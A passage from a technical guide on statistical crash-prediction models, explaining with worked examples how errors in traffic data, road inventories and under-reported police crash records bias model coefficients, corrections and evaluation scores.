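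When the same error affects a whole class of roads, it can look like a property of those roads in a model's results. If an agency overstates traffic by half on every local street but has accurate figures for its main roads, the coefficient for local streets in the standard count model will be about 0.41 too low. The developer might conclude that something about local streets, such as lower speeds, prevents a third of their crashes.

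Estimates for uncounted streets cause a different problem. An agency might take the average of the few residential streets it has counted, say 600 vehicles a day, and assign it to all the others. A dead-end street with 100 vehicles a day would then appear to have a sixth of its true crash rate, while a popular shortcut with 1,800 would appear to have three times its true rate. The model has no input that accounts for the difference in traffic, so it will probably predict too many crashes on the dead end and too few on the shortcut.

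A developer should ask the agency which traffic volumes are counts and which are estimates, and report test results for the two groups separately. If the agency has counts that it did not use to make the estimates, the developer can compare them with the estimates to see how large the errors are. The developer could also measure the errors by counting traffic on a few dozen randomly chosen local streets.

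Even a perfectly accurate annual average is little help in testing how dangerous a road is at a given hour. Suppose a road carries 10,000 vehicles a day, including 800 between 5 and 6 p.m. and 50 between 3 and 4 a.m. In a year, police record eight crashes in the afternoon hour and two in the night hour. Per vehicle, the night hour is four times as dangerous as the afternoon hour. An analyst with only the annual average would assume about 417 vehicles in each hour and conclude that the afternoon hour is four times as dangerous.

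The developer of a short-term risk model can still check how many crashes police record at 3 a.m. without any traffic data. But a claim about the risk to each driver at that hour requires traffic counts for that hour, from permanent counters or from vehicles' GPS data. (The same applies to driverless taxis, which may work in busier places and at different hours than the average human driver.)

### Errors in traffic data on the streets of Leeds

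GPS data cover many roads that have no traffic counter, but they have errors of their own. Gilardi, Borgoni and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement Error Models for Spatial Network Lattice Data*, studied how such errors affect a crash model for the main roads of Leeds, England. They downloaded the road network from TomTom, a navigation company, which had already divided about 600 kilometers of road into roughly 12,000 segments and estimated the traffic on each. They matched the segments to 7,125 injury crashes that police recorded from 2011 to 2019. They acknowledge that some crashes go unreported, but they corrected only for errors in the traffic data.

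TomTom counts only vehicles that carry a device sending it data. Where official traffic counts were also available, TomTom had captured an average of 7.5 percent of the traffic. That share varies from road to road, so multiplying every figure by about 13 would give totals that are too high for some roads and too low for others.

Random errors of this kind make the relationship between traffic and crashes look weaker than it is. The roads with the highest recorded volumes include some whose volumes are too high by mistake, and those roads have fewer crashes than their recorded traffic would suggest. At the low end, some roads have more traffic than recorded, and more crashes to match. In a simple linear regression, the effect is:

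estimated slope = true slope × *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of the true traffic values and *E* is the variance of the errors. If *E* is a quarter of *V*, the estimated slope is 80 percent of the true one.

Gilardi and colleagues compared three versions of their model. The first treated the TomTom figures as correct, the second allowed for errors that were independent between segments, and the third allowed neighboring segments to have similar errors. The last two columns convert the published coefficients into more familiar terms.

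| Treatment of traffic errors | Traffic coefficient | Increase in crash rate if traffic doubles | Secondary roads' crash rate compared with motorways', at equal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.216 | 16% | 1.6 times |
| Independent errors | 0.402 | 32% | 2.6 times |
| Similar errors on neighboring segments | 0.506 | 42% | 2.5 times |

The last column shows that a coefficient can be wrong even when its own input seems sound. Road type was recorded the same way in all three versions, but correcting the traffic figures still changed its coefficient considerably. Motorways carry more traffic than secondary roads, so when the model underestimates the effect of traffic, it also underestimates how safe motorways are for the traffic they carry.

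The direction of the correction is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The third version's traffic coefficient fell from 0.506 to 0.300 when the researchers used only the last three years of crashes, and rose to 0.645 when they used the last five. The three-year figure uses the crashes closest in time to the traffic data, which all came from 2019, but it also relies on the fewest crashes. The third version also estimated much larger errors in the TomTom data than the comparison with official counts had suggested. Another city should measure its own errors rather than use a coefficient from Leeds.

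The study does not show that the correction improves predictions, either, because Gilardi and colleagues tested the model on the same crashes they had used to fit it. An uncorrected model may predict new crashes just as well if the new traffic data have the same kinds of errors, because it has learned how crashes relate to *recorded* traffic. The correction matters more when an agency wants to know what would happen if traffic doubled, or when it replaces the GPS figures with better counts.

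### Segment length and matching

The way an agency divides its roads into segments can hide a danger even when every entry in the inventory is correct. Suppose a two-mile segment of country road includes a sharp bend a tenth of a mile long. Over five years, four crashes happen on the bend and four on the remaining 1.9 miles.

| Stretch | Length | Crashes | Crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 0.1 miles | 4 | 40 |
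| Straights | 1.9 miles | 4 | 2.1 |
| Whole segment | 2 miles | 8 | 4 |

A model with one row for the whole segment learns a rate of four crashes per mile. That is a tenth of the true rate on the bend and almost twice the rate on the straights. An agency that ranks its segments by crashes per mile could easily overlook the bend.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend starting a new segment wherever the road's characteristics change, and cite research finding that segments with uniform characteristics work best for ranking roads. But an agency can do this only for characteristics it records. Curves are not among the required elements, so a segment that ends where the surface or the number of lanes changes may continue through a curve.

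Cutting every road into short segments creates other problems. The *Highway Safety Manual* generally recommends segments of 0.1 miles, according to Hamilton and colleagues, but many segments that short will have no recorded crashes. In Leeds, where segments averaged 49 meters, more than 85 percent had none in three years. Location errors in police reports also matter more when segments are short.

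A simple check is to fit the model with two segment lengths and compare the roads it ranks as most dangerous. If the lists differ greatly, the ranking depends too much on where the segment boundaries fall.

Software can also match a crash to the wrong road. Gilardi and colleagues discarded crashes more than 10 meters from any road in their network and moved the rest to the nearest point on it. Their network contained only main roads, so they needed a rule like this to exclude crashes on side streets. However, the rule would keep a crash eight meters down a side street and assign it to the main road. It would also discard a crash on the main road if the recorded position was 12 meters off.

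No distance limit avoids both errors, so a developer should try several and record how many crashes each one excludes. Comparing the street names in a sample of crash reports with the names of the matched segments also helps. This check may need a separate street map, because street names are not among the required elements for local roads.

### Inventories older or newer than the crashes

An inventory usually describes the road on one date, while the crashes cover several years. For example, a city might replace a junction's stop sign with traffic lights in 2023 after a series of crashes. A developer who joins the 2025 inventory to crashes from 2020 to 2024 would then assign the earlier crashes to a junction with traffic lights. The model might learn that traffic lights cause crashes, even though the city installed them because of the crashes.

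An older inventory has the opposite problem. If it still lists the stop sign, the model will attribute any improvement from the lights to the stop sign.

In the preferred Leeds model, segments with traffic lights had about 1.5 times the crash rate of otherwise similar segments, and those with pedestrian crossings had about 1.4 times. Gilardi and colleagues point out that both are typically near high-risk areas, so even with perfect dates, these figures would not show how installing a crossing affects the crash rate.

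Ideally, the inventory records when each feature changed, so the developer can match every crash to the road as it was that day. If the agency has only yearly copies, the developer can use the copy closest in date to each crash. If it has only a single copy, the developer can at least ask for a list of construction projects and leave out the affected segments for the years before the work.

### Inventories built from images

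Software can fill some of these gaps by finding road features in aerial or street-level photographs. Zhao and colleagues did this with satellite images when they built TrafficSafe. Images work well for identifying lanes, medians, surface types, crosswalks and junction layouts, and they can cover the local roads for which states have the least data.

Developers of such software often report mean average precision, which averages performance over the types of object the software detects. A good average can hide poor results for one type, so a crash-model developer who needs crosswalk data should ask for the crosswalk results. Overall accuracy can also mislead when a feature is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 junctions have a crosswalk, and the software finds 90 of them but also reports crosswalks at 45 junctions that have none.

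| | Software reports a crosswalk | Software reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 90 | 10 |
| No crosswalk | 45 | 855 |

The software classifies 94.5 percent of the junctions correctly, but a third of the crosswalks it reports do not exist. That share would probably be higher in a rural county with fewer crosswalks.

These errors weaken a crash model in much the same way as errors in traffic volume. If junctions with crosswalks truly had twice as many crashes as the others, the junctions labeled as having crosswalks would have about 1.65 times as many as the rest, so a developer would underestimate the difference by about a third.

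A photograph can't show how much traffic a street carries in a year or how many people cross it. It may show a lamp post but not whether the lamp works, or a row of parked cars but not whether they are there at night. Trees and bridges hide parts of the road from above, and speed-limit signs are hard to read from an aircraft. An inventory made from images is only as current as the images, which may come from different years in different neighborhoods.

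Using one model's output to test another creates a further risk. Suppose the image model that builds a roadway inventory misses faded crosswalks, which are most common in neighborhoods where the city neglects its streets. A crash-prediction model trained on this inventory could still score well on held-out crashes, because the roadway data for those crashes would have the same omissions. Comparing the inventory with a second image model's output might not reveal the problem either, since both models could miss the same crosswalks, such as those under trees.

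Estimated traffic volumes can create the same kind of circularity. If an agency estimates traffic from population and road type, a second model that uses the same inputs will tend to match the agency's estimates, whether or not either is close to the real traffic.

Developers can measure the software's accuracy by having people check a random sample of places without seeing its answers. In the National Academies survey, 13 of 31 departments said they used field reviews to check local road data, while most relied on spot checks or on whether the values seemed reasonable. If the software gets a feature right about 90 percent of the time, checking 400 randomly chosen sites would measure that accuracy to within about three percentage points. The sample has to include places where the software found nothing, because any crosswalks it missed will be there. For a rare feature, the developer should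 add sites where the software reported one, and weight the results so that the added sites do not count too heavily.

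## Training on incomplete counts: the bias and how to correct it

The number of crashes in police records equals the number that occurred multiplied by the reporting rate, so a count model trained on those records makes predictions that reflect both. This distorts the model's comparisons between roads to a degree that depends on how the reporting rate varies with the model's inputs.

### What a count model learns

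Suppose the actual number of crashes on a segment in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean *μ*, and police record each crash with probability *p*, independently of the others. Police could end up with exactly *r* reports because there were *r* crashes and they recorded all of them, because there were *r* + 1 and they missed one, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives the probability of *r* reports:

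P(*r*) = Σ [exp(−*μ*) *μ*ⁿ ÷ *n*!] × [*n*! ÷ (*r*! (*n* − *r*)!)] × *p*ʳ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ, summed over *n* = *r*, *r* + 1, …

The first bracket is the probability of *n* crashes, and the rest is the probability that police record *r* of them. The two *n*! terms cancel. After moving everything that doesn't depend on *n* outside the sum, the part left inside is the series for exp((1 − *p*)*μ*), so the result simplifies to:

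P(*r*) = exp(−*pμ*) (*pμ*)ʳ ÷ *r*!

This is again a Poisson distribution, but with mean *pμ*. Statisticians call the process thinning. It works the same way for the negative binomial distribution in the standard count model, where it multiplies the mean by *p* and leaves *α* unchanged.

Both *μ* and *p* can depend on a road feature *x*. If log *μ* = *b* + *βx* and log *p* = *g* + *γx*, then:

log(*pμ*) = (*b* + *g*) + (*β* + *γ*)*x*

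The model's slope for the feature therefore estimates *β* + *γ*, the effect on crashes plus the effect on reporting. If reporting does not vary with the feature, *γ* is zero and only the constant is wrong.

The table shows an invented arterial road and an invented street with many cyclists. They carry the same amount of traffic.

| Street | Actual crashes | Reporting rate | Police-reported crashes |
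|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Cycling street | 80 | 20% | 16 |

The arterial has 1.25 times as many crashes as the cycling street, but 3.1 times as many recorded crashes. On the log scale, the true difference is 0.22 and the difference in reporting adds 0.92, for a total of 1.14. About four-fifths of the difference the model learns between these streets therefore comes from reporting.

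The error can also reverse a comparison. Suppose unlit bends have 50 percent more crashes than lit ones, but police are half as likely to record a crash on an unlit bend because drivers often leave before anyone sees them. The unlit bends would then have 25 percent fewer recorded crashes.

Police may not record each crash independently of the others. During an ice storm, for example, they may stop attending minor collisions, so the reporting rate falls as the number of crashes rises. A short-term risk model trained on the reports would then underestimate the danger of ice.

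### More data and more flexible models

If the counts of 50 and 16 cover one year, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 5.5. Ten years of data at the same rates would narrow it to between 2.6 and 3.7. The true ratio of 1.25 lies outside both intervals, so the extra data make the estimate look more certain without correcting its bias.

Replacing the formula with a neural network doesn't remove the bias either, because the network still trains on police counts. The prediction with the smallest average error on those counts is *pμ*, so a better network gets closer to *pμ*, not to *μ*. Short-term risk models have the same bias. Because crashes are rare, the estimated crash probability is close to the true probability multiplied by *p*.

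A flexible model may pick up differences in reporting that a simpler one would average out. Suppose one police department records 60 percent of crashes and its neighbor records 30 percent. Unlike a formula that uses only traffic and the number of lanes, a neural network that also has each road's coordinates can represent the boundary between them, and it will predict half as much danger on the side where police record 30 percent. This will make it better at predicting police reports but worse at comparing the danger of roads on either side of the boundary.

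*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes deep-learning crash models for learning only correlations from police reports, which it says miss 30 to 40 percent of minor or non-injury crashes. Blincoe and colleagues estimated a higher figure, about 60 percent, for property-damage-only crashes, but the models have the same problem of incomplete data at either level.

### Severity models

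Because police miss minor crashes more often than serious ones, a severity model trains on crashes that are, on average, more serious than crashes as a whole. The next table uses invented data to compare crashes into trees with other crashes. In this example, police record 80 percent of the crashes that cause a serious injury and 40 percent of the rest.

| Crash type | Actual: serious | Actual: other | Recorded: serious | Recorded: other | True share serious | Recorded share serious |
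|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into a tree | 20 | 80 | 16 | 32 | 20% | 33% |
| Other | 10 | 90 | 8 | 36 | 10% | 18% |

The records overstate the chance of a serious injury in both groups, and they show a difference of 15 percentage points between the groups when the true difference is 10. The odds ratio, however, is correct. The true odds of a serious injury are 20 to 80 for tree crashes and 10 to 90 for other crashes, a ratio of 2.25. The recorded odds, 16 to 32 and 8 to 36, give the same ratio.

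Logistic regression works with odds, so here it would estimate the right slope for trees but the wrong constant. A developer could use the slope but not the predicted probabilities. The slope is right only if the reporting rate depends on severity alone. If drivers who hit a tree without being badly hurt tend to drive away, and police record only 20 percent of those crashes, the recorded odds become 16 to 16. The odds ratio then doubles to 4.5, which makes the slope wrong too.

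Ye (2011), in *Investigating the Effects of Sample Size, Model Misspecification and Underreporting*, tested how three common severity models perform when reporting depends only on severity. For each model, Ye simulated 50,000 crashes with five severity levels and a true value of 1 for every slope, deleted some records from one level, refitted the model and repeated this 100 times.

- **Multinomial logit**, which extends logistic regression to several categories, behaved as the odds calculation predicts. Deleting 80 percent of one level moved that level's constant from 0 to −1.61, which is the logarithm of 0.2, and left the slopes at 1.00.
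- **Ordered probit**, which treats severity as a single scale with cut-off points, did slightly worse. Its slope fell to 0.94 when the lowest level lost 80 percent of its records and to 0.89 when the highest level did.
- **Mixed logit**, which lets an effect vary from crash to crash, did worst. The average of its varying slope fell to 0.79 when the lowest level lost 80 percent of its records. When the loss was in the reference level, with which the model compares the others, it fell to 0.40.

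The most flexible of the three models was also the most sensitive to missing records. *Analysis of crash severities using nested logit model* similarly reports that under-reporting is more of a problem for nested logit, which groups similar severity levels, than for multinomial logit.

Ye recommends using fatal crashes as the reference level because police miss so few of them. In a multinomial logit model, this brings the estimated constants closer to their true values but doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't help a developer who only needs predictions.

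Yamamoto, Hashiji and Shankar, in *Underreporting in traffic accident data, bias in parameters*, tested for this bias by fitting severity models to real crash data with and without an adjustment for missing minor crashes. The unadjusted models overestimated the effects of fixed objects, environmental conditions, and separate lap and shoulder belts on severity, but not the effect of combined belts. The bias was largest when they allowed for both missing possible-injury crashes and missing property-damage-only crashes.

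The adjustment estimated the true mix of severities from the reported crashes themselves, and Ye points out that nobody confirmed how well it worked. The study is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of its size.

### The case for tolerating missing records

Snow, Porter and Williams (2015), in *Underreporting of wildlife-vehicle collisions does not hinder predictive models for large ungulates*, argue that missing records are less of a concern than many researchers assume. They treated 8,060 reported deer collisions in central Illinois and 1,067 reported moose collisions in western Maine as two complete datasets, and fitted logistic regressions comparing the collision sites with other points on the roads. They then deleted records in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 95 percent, and refitted the models 10,000 times at each step.

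When Snow and colleagues deleted records at random, the average coefficients were stable even with 95 percent of the records gone. The confidence intervals stayed fairly stable until about 70 percent were gone, and beyond that they were at least twice their original width. Earlier studies had estimated that 42 to 50 percent of deer collisions are reported. Snow and colleagues concluded that concern about under-reporting should not stop agencies from using such databases.

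The first result is expected under thinning, because deleting records at random gives every site the same reporting rate, so *γ* is zero and the slopes should not change. The 70 percent figure mostly reflects sample size. The width of a confidence interval is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of records, so it doubles when a quarter of them remain. Whether the wider interval is still useful depends on the original number of records.

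The design could not detect errors in the total number of collisions. After each deletion, the researchers compared the remaining collision sites with an equal number of other sites, so the models' training data did not reflect how common collisions were.

Snow and colleagues also tested non-random loss by deleting deer collisions only in the 10 least urban of the 50 counties, which had 18 percent of the records. The coefficient for deer abundance began to shift when only 5 percent of the collisions in those counties were missing, and shifted further as more were deleted. Those counties had an average abundance index of 1,043, compared with 633 elsewhere, so the deletions removed collisions where deer were more common. Five other coefficients shifted slightly, without changing the conclusions. In Maine, a similar test in one county changed the coefficient for terrain steepness enough to alter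 its statistical significance.

This is the *β* + *γ* result in real data. A coefficient shifts if its variable differs between places with good and poor reporting, and otherwise changes little. In the two-street example, the shift is large because reporting depends on the type of street.

Random deletion preserves any bias already in the records. If someone randomly deletes half of the records for the arterial and the cycling street, 25 and 8 remain, and the ratio is still 3.1. The stability of the coefficients therefore doesn't support the researchers' further inference that the original records were close to the truth. The Illinois file may well have been biased, because it contained only collisions that injured someone or caused at least $1,500 of damage.

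A developer can therefore tolerate a lot of missing data if the reporting rate is unrelated to the model's inputs, but can't test whether it is unrelated by deleting more records. Some losses are too large even if they are random. As Bello and colleagues point out, the rule change in North Dakota pushed reported animal collisions far below the level that Snow and colleagues considered safe.

### Why one set of counts is not enough

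Correcting the bias by estimating both the reporting rate and the number of crashes requires data beyond police counts, which depend only on the product *pμ*. The table gives three explanations for the 50 and 16 reports on the two streets.

| Explanation | Arterial: crashes | Arterial: reporting rate | Cycling street: crashes | Cycling street: reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 80 | 20% |
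| B | 100 | 50% | 32 | 50% |
| C | 100 | 50% | 160 | 10% |

The arterial is about three times as dangerous as the cycling street under B, but less dangerous under C. All three predict the same distribution of police reports, so no statistical test on the reports can distinguish them, however much data there is. The scatter in the counts doesn't help either, because thinning leaves *α* unchanged.

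An under-reporting model has one equation for crashes and another for *p*, the probability that a crash is reported. Software can estimate the two separately if the developer assumes that some variable, such as the distance to the nearest police station, affects only reporting. The model then treats that variable's effect on the counts as an effect on *p*. The assumption fails if police stations tend to be in busy districts, where crashes are also more common.

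The overall reporting rate is harder still to estimate this way. The reporting equation is often a logistic curve, which flattens as the probability approaches 100 percent. The software can estimate how close reporting is to complete from how much the counts level off, but a different curve would give a different estimate.

Ye describes two Poisson models of this kind, from Kumara and Chin in 2005 and Ma in 2009, and notes that neither study checked its estimates against actual crash numbers. *A method to account for and estimate underreporting in crash frequency research* compares a negative binomial version with models that let a feature's effect vary from site to site. If the two kinds of model give different results, the assumptions matter, but the comparison can't show which assumptions are right.

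A second source of data can replace some of the assumptions. Suppose an ambulance service independently records 40 of the 80 crashes on the cycling street. Police should have reports on about 8 of those 40, so the developer can estimate a police reporting rate of 20 percent, which rules out explanations B and C. This is capture–recapture applied to one street, with the same weaknesses.

The second source only needs to cover some of the roads. In Leeds, Gilardi and colleagues had accurate official traffic counts for only about 200 sites, and used them to measure the errors in GPS data for all the main roads. A city could similarly link police and ambulance records for a sample of streets, as long as the sample includes every type of street that the model compares.

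### Choosing a correction

Each of the following corrections relies on outside data, an assumption or both.

| Correction | What it needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Published factors | A reporting rate for each group that the model compares | A single factor for all roads leaves the comparisons unchanged |
| Weighting by severity | Relative reporting rates for the severity levels | Reporting also varies within a severity level |
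| Joint model of crashes and reporting | A second record of crashes, with locations | The second record misses the same crashes |
| Recovery from impact speeds | Measured speeds and an assumed shape for their true distribution | The assumed shape is wrong |
| Recovery of mislabeled records | Detailed records and some reliable labels | The missing crashes have no record at all |

The simplest correction is to divide each count by a published reporting rate. Blincoe and colleagues' national estimates imply multiplying property-damage-only crashes by about 2.5 and injury crashes by about 1.5. These factors can improve a national total, but they do little for a comparison of roads. If two roads have 50 and 16 reported injury crashes, the corrected counts are about 73 and 23, and the ratio is still 3.1.

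A correct comparison of the two streets requires a separate reporting rate for each. Dividing 50 by 0.5 and 16 by 0.2 recovers the true counts of 100 and 80. But if the best available estimate of the cycling street's rate is 30 percent instead of the true 20 percent, its corrected count is only 53 crashes, and the arterial still looks almost twice as dangerous.

The choice of source can matter even more. Ye cites a review of 49 studies from 13 countries that found 75 percent of slight injuries unreported, which implies a correction factor of 4. Blincoe and colleagues' estimate for minor injuries in the United States implies a factor of 1.5.

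Developers should also avoid multiplying the counts before fitting the model. If they turn 16 reports into 80 crashes, the software calculates a standard error of about 9, as if police had counted all 80. The correct figure is about 20, because the estimate rests on only 16 reports. Multiplying also leaves a street with no reports at zero, however low its reporting rate.

It is better to keep the original counts and put the reporting rate into the formula for the mean, in the same way as exposure:

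mean police reports = traffic × length × reporting rate × crash rate

The model then estimates the actual crash rate and correctly accounts for the uncertainty in the counts. It still treats the reporting rate as exact, so the developer should refit it with higher and lower reporting rates.

### Weighting by severity

In a severity model, the developer can weight each record by one divided by the reporting rate for its severity level. If police record 25 percent of property-damage-only crashes, each one in the file gets a weight of four. Only the ratios between the weights affect the coefficients, so the developer needs only the relative reporting rates across severity levels.

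Ye tested this on 26,175 police records of single vehicles hitting fixed objects on rural highways. Ye treated the file as complete, then deleted 5 percent of the fatal crashes, 20 percent of the crashes coded A, 30 percent of B, 50 percent of C and 75 percent of O. The table shows the total error in each model's coefficients compared with those from the full file. Lower is better, and the figures are comparable only within a column.

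| Weights used | Multinomial logit | Mixed logit | Ordered probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 11.24 | 2.35 |
| Correct rates for all levels | 1.99 | 6.03 | 0.68 |
| Only O, assuming 50% missing | 3.27 | 7.65 | 1.14 |
| Only fatal, assuming 5% missing | 4.08 | 11.50 | 2.42 |

Correct weights improved all three models. Weighting only the property-damage-only crashes also helped, even though the assumed rate was 50 percent and the actual rate was 75 percent. But weighting only the fatal crashes made every model slightly worse than no correction, because it increased the influence of crashes that were already over-represented. Ye recommends that developers who don't know the rates correct only the property-damage-only crashes, using a reasonable figure from earlier research.

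This test favors the method because Ye deleted records at random within each severity level. Real reporting rates probably differ within a level too, as the Umeå figures for cyclists and car occupants suggest. Giving every record with code C the same weight would then leave cyclists under-represented. A developer with linked hospital data could calculate separate weights for cyclists and car occupants, though a few cyclists with very large weights could dominate the results.

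The weights that NHTSA supplies with CRSS scale the sample up only to the total number of police-reported crashes, so a developer who wants to correct for under-reporting has to multiply them by a second set of weights.

### Modeling crashes and reporting together

A joint model estimates the number of crashes and the reporting process together, using a second source of data to estimate the reporting process. Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Copula-Based Approach for Accommodating the Underreporting Effect in Wildlife‒Vehicle Crash Analysis*, built one for animal collisions on 10 highways in Washington State. Their second source was the carcasses that crews removed. Road segments averaged 0.24 reported collisions and 0.94 carcasses over five years.

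The researchers marked a segment as under-reported if it had more carcasses than reported collisions. They fitted a negative binomial model to the reported collisions and used a logistic model for whether a segment was marked as under-reported. They linked the two models with a copula, a function that lets two outcomes be correlated while each keeps its own distribution.

Road segments in rolling or mountainous terrain had fewer reported animal collisions but were more likely to be under-reported. A model of reported collisions alone could lead an agency to conclude that hilly roads have fewer animal collisions, when part of the difference may be in reporting. Busier segments had more reported collisions and were less likely to be under-reported, which the researchers attributed to more people being there to call the police.

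The under-reporting mark is crude, however. If a segment had ten collisions but only one report and one carcass, the researchers treated the single report as the true count. The mark also doesn't show how many collisions are missing, and the collision half of the model still predicts reported collisions. The model therefore accounts for a link between collisions and reporting but doesn't estimate the actual number of collisions.

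Zou and colleagues found that the joint model identified dangerous segments more accurately than the standard one. But they measured accuracy against the larger of the carcass and collision counts, and only the joint model had used the carcass counts, through the under-reporting mark. A fairer test would use a separate set of carcass counts that neither model had used.

The method also can't work where nobody counts carcasses, and Bello and colleagues say most states don't count them. For ordinary crashes, ambulance records or 911 calls could serve as the second source. If a developer can link them to police reports crash by crash, the overlap can be used to estimate the reporting rate for each type of road, instead of a yes-or-no mark.

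### Recovering low-speed crashes

Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, estimates missing crashes without a second source. The method uses delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact, and relies on two assumptions. The first is that the true number of crashes falls exponentially as delta-v rises, so the gentlest impacts are the most common. The second is that the chance of a crash entering the data rises with delta-v along a logistic curve. The recorded crashes should then follow the product of the two:

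recorded crashes at delta-v *v* ∝ exp(−*λv*) × 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(*v* − *m*) ÷ *s*)]

Here *λ* sets how quickly crashes become rarer as delta-v rises, *m* is the delta-v at which half of crashes enter the data, and *s* sets how gradually the share recorded rises. Morando fitted the formula to 572 CISS vehicles in rear-end crashes without injuries, which represent about 1.2 million vehicles under the survey's weights. The estimates were *λ* = 0.12, *m* = 12.2 km/h and *s* = 1.3.

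An exponential distribution with that *λ* places about 77 percent of crashes below 12.2 km/h, a range where the data include few crashes. Morando therefore estimates that 77 percent of the vehicles are missing and adds 3.8 million simulated vehicles to complete the dataset.

Morando describes these vehicles as unreported, but CISS's towing requirement also excludes many crashes that police recorded. Morando cites 2.2 million police-reported vehicles in such rear-end crashes. If the true total is 5 million, about 56 percent are missing from police reports, which is close to Blincoe and colleagues' estimate of 60 percent for all vehicles in property-damage-only crashes.

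That agreement is encouraging, but the result depends heavily on the exponential shape. CISS contains few low-speed crashes, so the data can't show how many occur. The same records could arise if low-speed crashes were uncommon and crashes at every speed were equally likely to enter the data. This is the same problem as separating *μ* from *p*, but with speed instead of road type. Morando, who works for the vehicle-safety company Autoliv, acknowledges that such samples don't contain enough information to recover what is missing, and advises caution until someone validates the figure.

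The stated uncertainty is also too small. The 95 percent interval for *m* runs from 12.2 to 12.2, apparently because the software treated the weighted total of 1.2 million as the sample size, when there were only 572 vehicles. In an earlier test on 250 simulated records, five plausible reconstructions added between 229 and 1,111 crashes, so the missing share could have been anywhere from 48 to 82 percent. (Morando gives this range as 18 to 52 percent, which is the share of crashes that were observed.)

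The recovered crashes include a delta-v, so they could help a developer estimate how likely an impact with a given delta-v is to injure someone, a calculation that also needs data on uninjured people. They can't be used to rank roads because they have no location.

### Recovering mislabeled animal collisions

Some crashes that seem to be missing are in the file under the wrong label. If an officer records that a car left the road at night but not that it swerved to avoid a deer, a count of animal collisions will omit it. Bello and colleagues trained software to look for these records using fields such as the time of day, lighting and number of vehicles.

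Before training the model, the researchers removed any field that revealed whether a crash was an animal collision, including some that were not obvious. Iowa uses a shortened report for animal collisions, so fields such as weather and lighting had the code for "not applicable" in about three-quarters of them and in very few other crashes. A model trained on those fields would have learned to recognize the shortened report. Removing them and similar fields left Iowa with eight usable fields, compared with 23 in Utah.

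The software can also estimate the total number of animal collisions, even if it misclassifies some records. One of the methods that the researchers tested uses this formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the software flags 6 percent of all records, detects 80 percent of animal collisions and wrongly flags 2 percent of other crashes. The estimated share of animal collisions is (6 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or about 5.1 percent.

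Bello and colleagues tested this approach by relabeling half of the known animal collisions in Colorado as other crashes. This lowered the recorded share of animal collisions by 1.91 percentage points, and their preferred method estimated the drop at 1.89 points. In a separate test, they retrained the software on the altered labels, and it still flagged 86 percent of the relabeled collisions.

An agency whose labels are incomplete can't expect the same accuracy. The estimate of the gap seems to have come from software trained on the original labels. If half the animal-collision labels were missing at random during training, software adjusted to match those labels would predict about half as many animal collisions as there really were, so the estimate would no longer show the gap. The agency therefore needs a sample of records with reliable labels, such as crashes whose narratives someone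 has read.

Software trained on other states' data is not a reliable substitute. Bello and colleagues trained it on three states and applied it to the fourth to estimate the share of crashes that involved animals. The estimate was close for Colorado. For Iowa, the estimates were between 1 and 3 percent, compared with 14 percent of recorded crashes, and for Illinois they were close to zero.

The method also can't find a collision that nobody reported, so it would recover few of the collisions missing from North Dakota's records since the rule change.

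### Using a range of reporting rates

A developer without a second source can still work out how much the reporting rates would have to differ to change a conclusion:

true ratio of crashes = recorded ratio ÷ ratio of reporting rates

The arterial has 3.1 times as many recorded crashes as the cycling street. If the same share of crashes is reported on both streets, it also has 3.1 times as many actual crashes. If the reporting rate is twice as high on the arterial, it has about 1.6 times as many, and if the rate is three times as high, the two streets have about the same number. If the rate is more than 3.1 times as high, the cycling street has more.

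The developer can then judge whether a threefold difference in reporting is plausible. It may be plausible between an arterial and a street with many cyclists, since police in several countries fail to record most injured cyclists. It would be surprising between two similar arterials in the same police district, so a recorded ratio of 3.1 there would be good evidence that one is more dangerous. If the recorded ratio were only 1.2, even a small difference in reporting could account for it.

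## Scoring a model against incomplete records

A developer who corrects the training data still needs a way to test the model. Testing on held-out police records can reveal problems that affect the training and test data differently, such as overfitting or a reporting rule that changed just before the test year, but it cannot reveal omissions that both share, whether the records are split at random or by year.

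### Precision, recall and calibration

Suppose a model covers 10,000 road-weeks, where a road-week is one road in one week. Crashes happen in 200 of them. The model flags 400 road-weeks as dangerous, and 120 of those have a crash.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that have a crash, here 120 ÷ 400, or 30 percent. Recall is the share of crashes that the model flags, here 120 ÷ 200, or 60 percent. The developer can't calculate either figure directly, because police records don't include all 200 crashes. The table shows what the developer would measure under two patterns of reporting. The model's predictions are the same in every column.

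| | All crashes | Police record half, at random | Police record 80% where the model flags, 20% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, crash | 120 | 60 | 96 |
| Flagged, no crash | 280 | 340 | 304 |
| Not flagged, crash | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| Not flagged, no crash | 9,520 | 9,560 | 9,584 |
| Precision | 30% | 15% | 24% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 86% |

If police record half the crashes at random, precision falls to 15 percent, because 60 correct flags are counted as false alarms. Recall stays at 60 percent, because the records leave out half of the crashes the model predicted and half of those it missed.

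In the last column, measured recall rises to 86 percent (96 of 112 recorded crashes). This could happen if the model flags busy arterials, where someone usually calls the police, and misses quiet streets, where drivers settle matters themselves. The model is no better at finding crashes than before, but its score is higher because the crashes it finds are more likely to be recorded.

The same effect can lead a developer to choose the worse of two models. Suppose half of the 200 crashes happen on arterials, where police record 80 percent, and half on residential streets, where they record 20 percent. Each model flags 400 road-weeks.

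| Model | Arterial crashes caught | Residential crashes caught | Actual recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags both kinds of street | 60 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Flags only arterials | 80 | 0 | 40% | 64% |

The arterial-only model catches 40 fewer crashes but gets the higher score.

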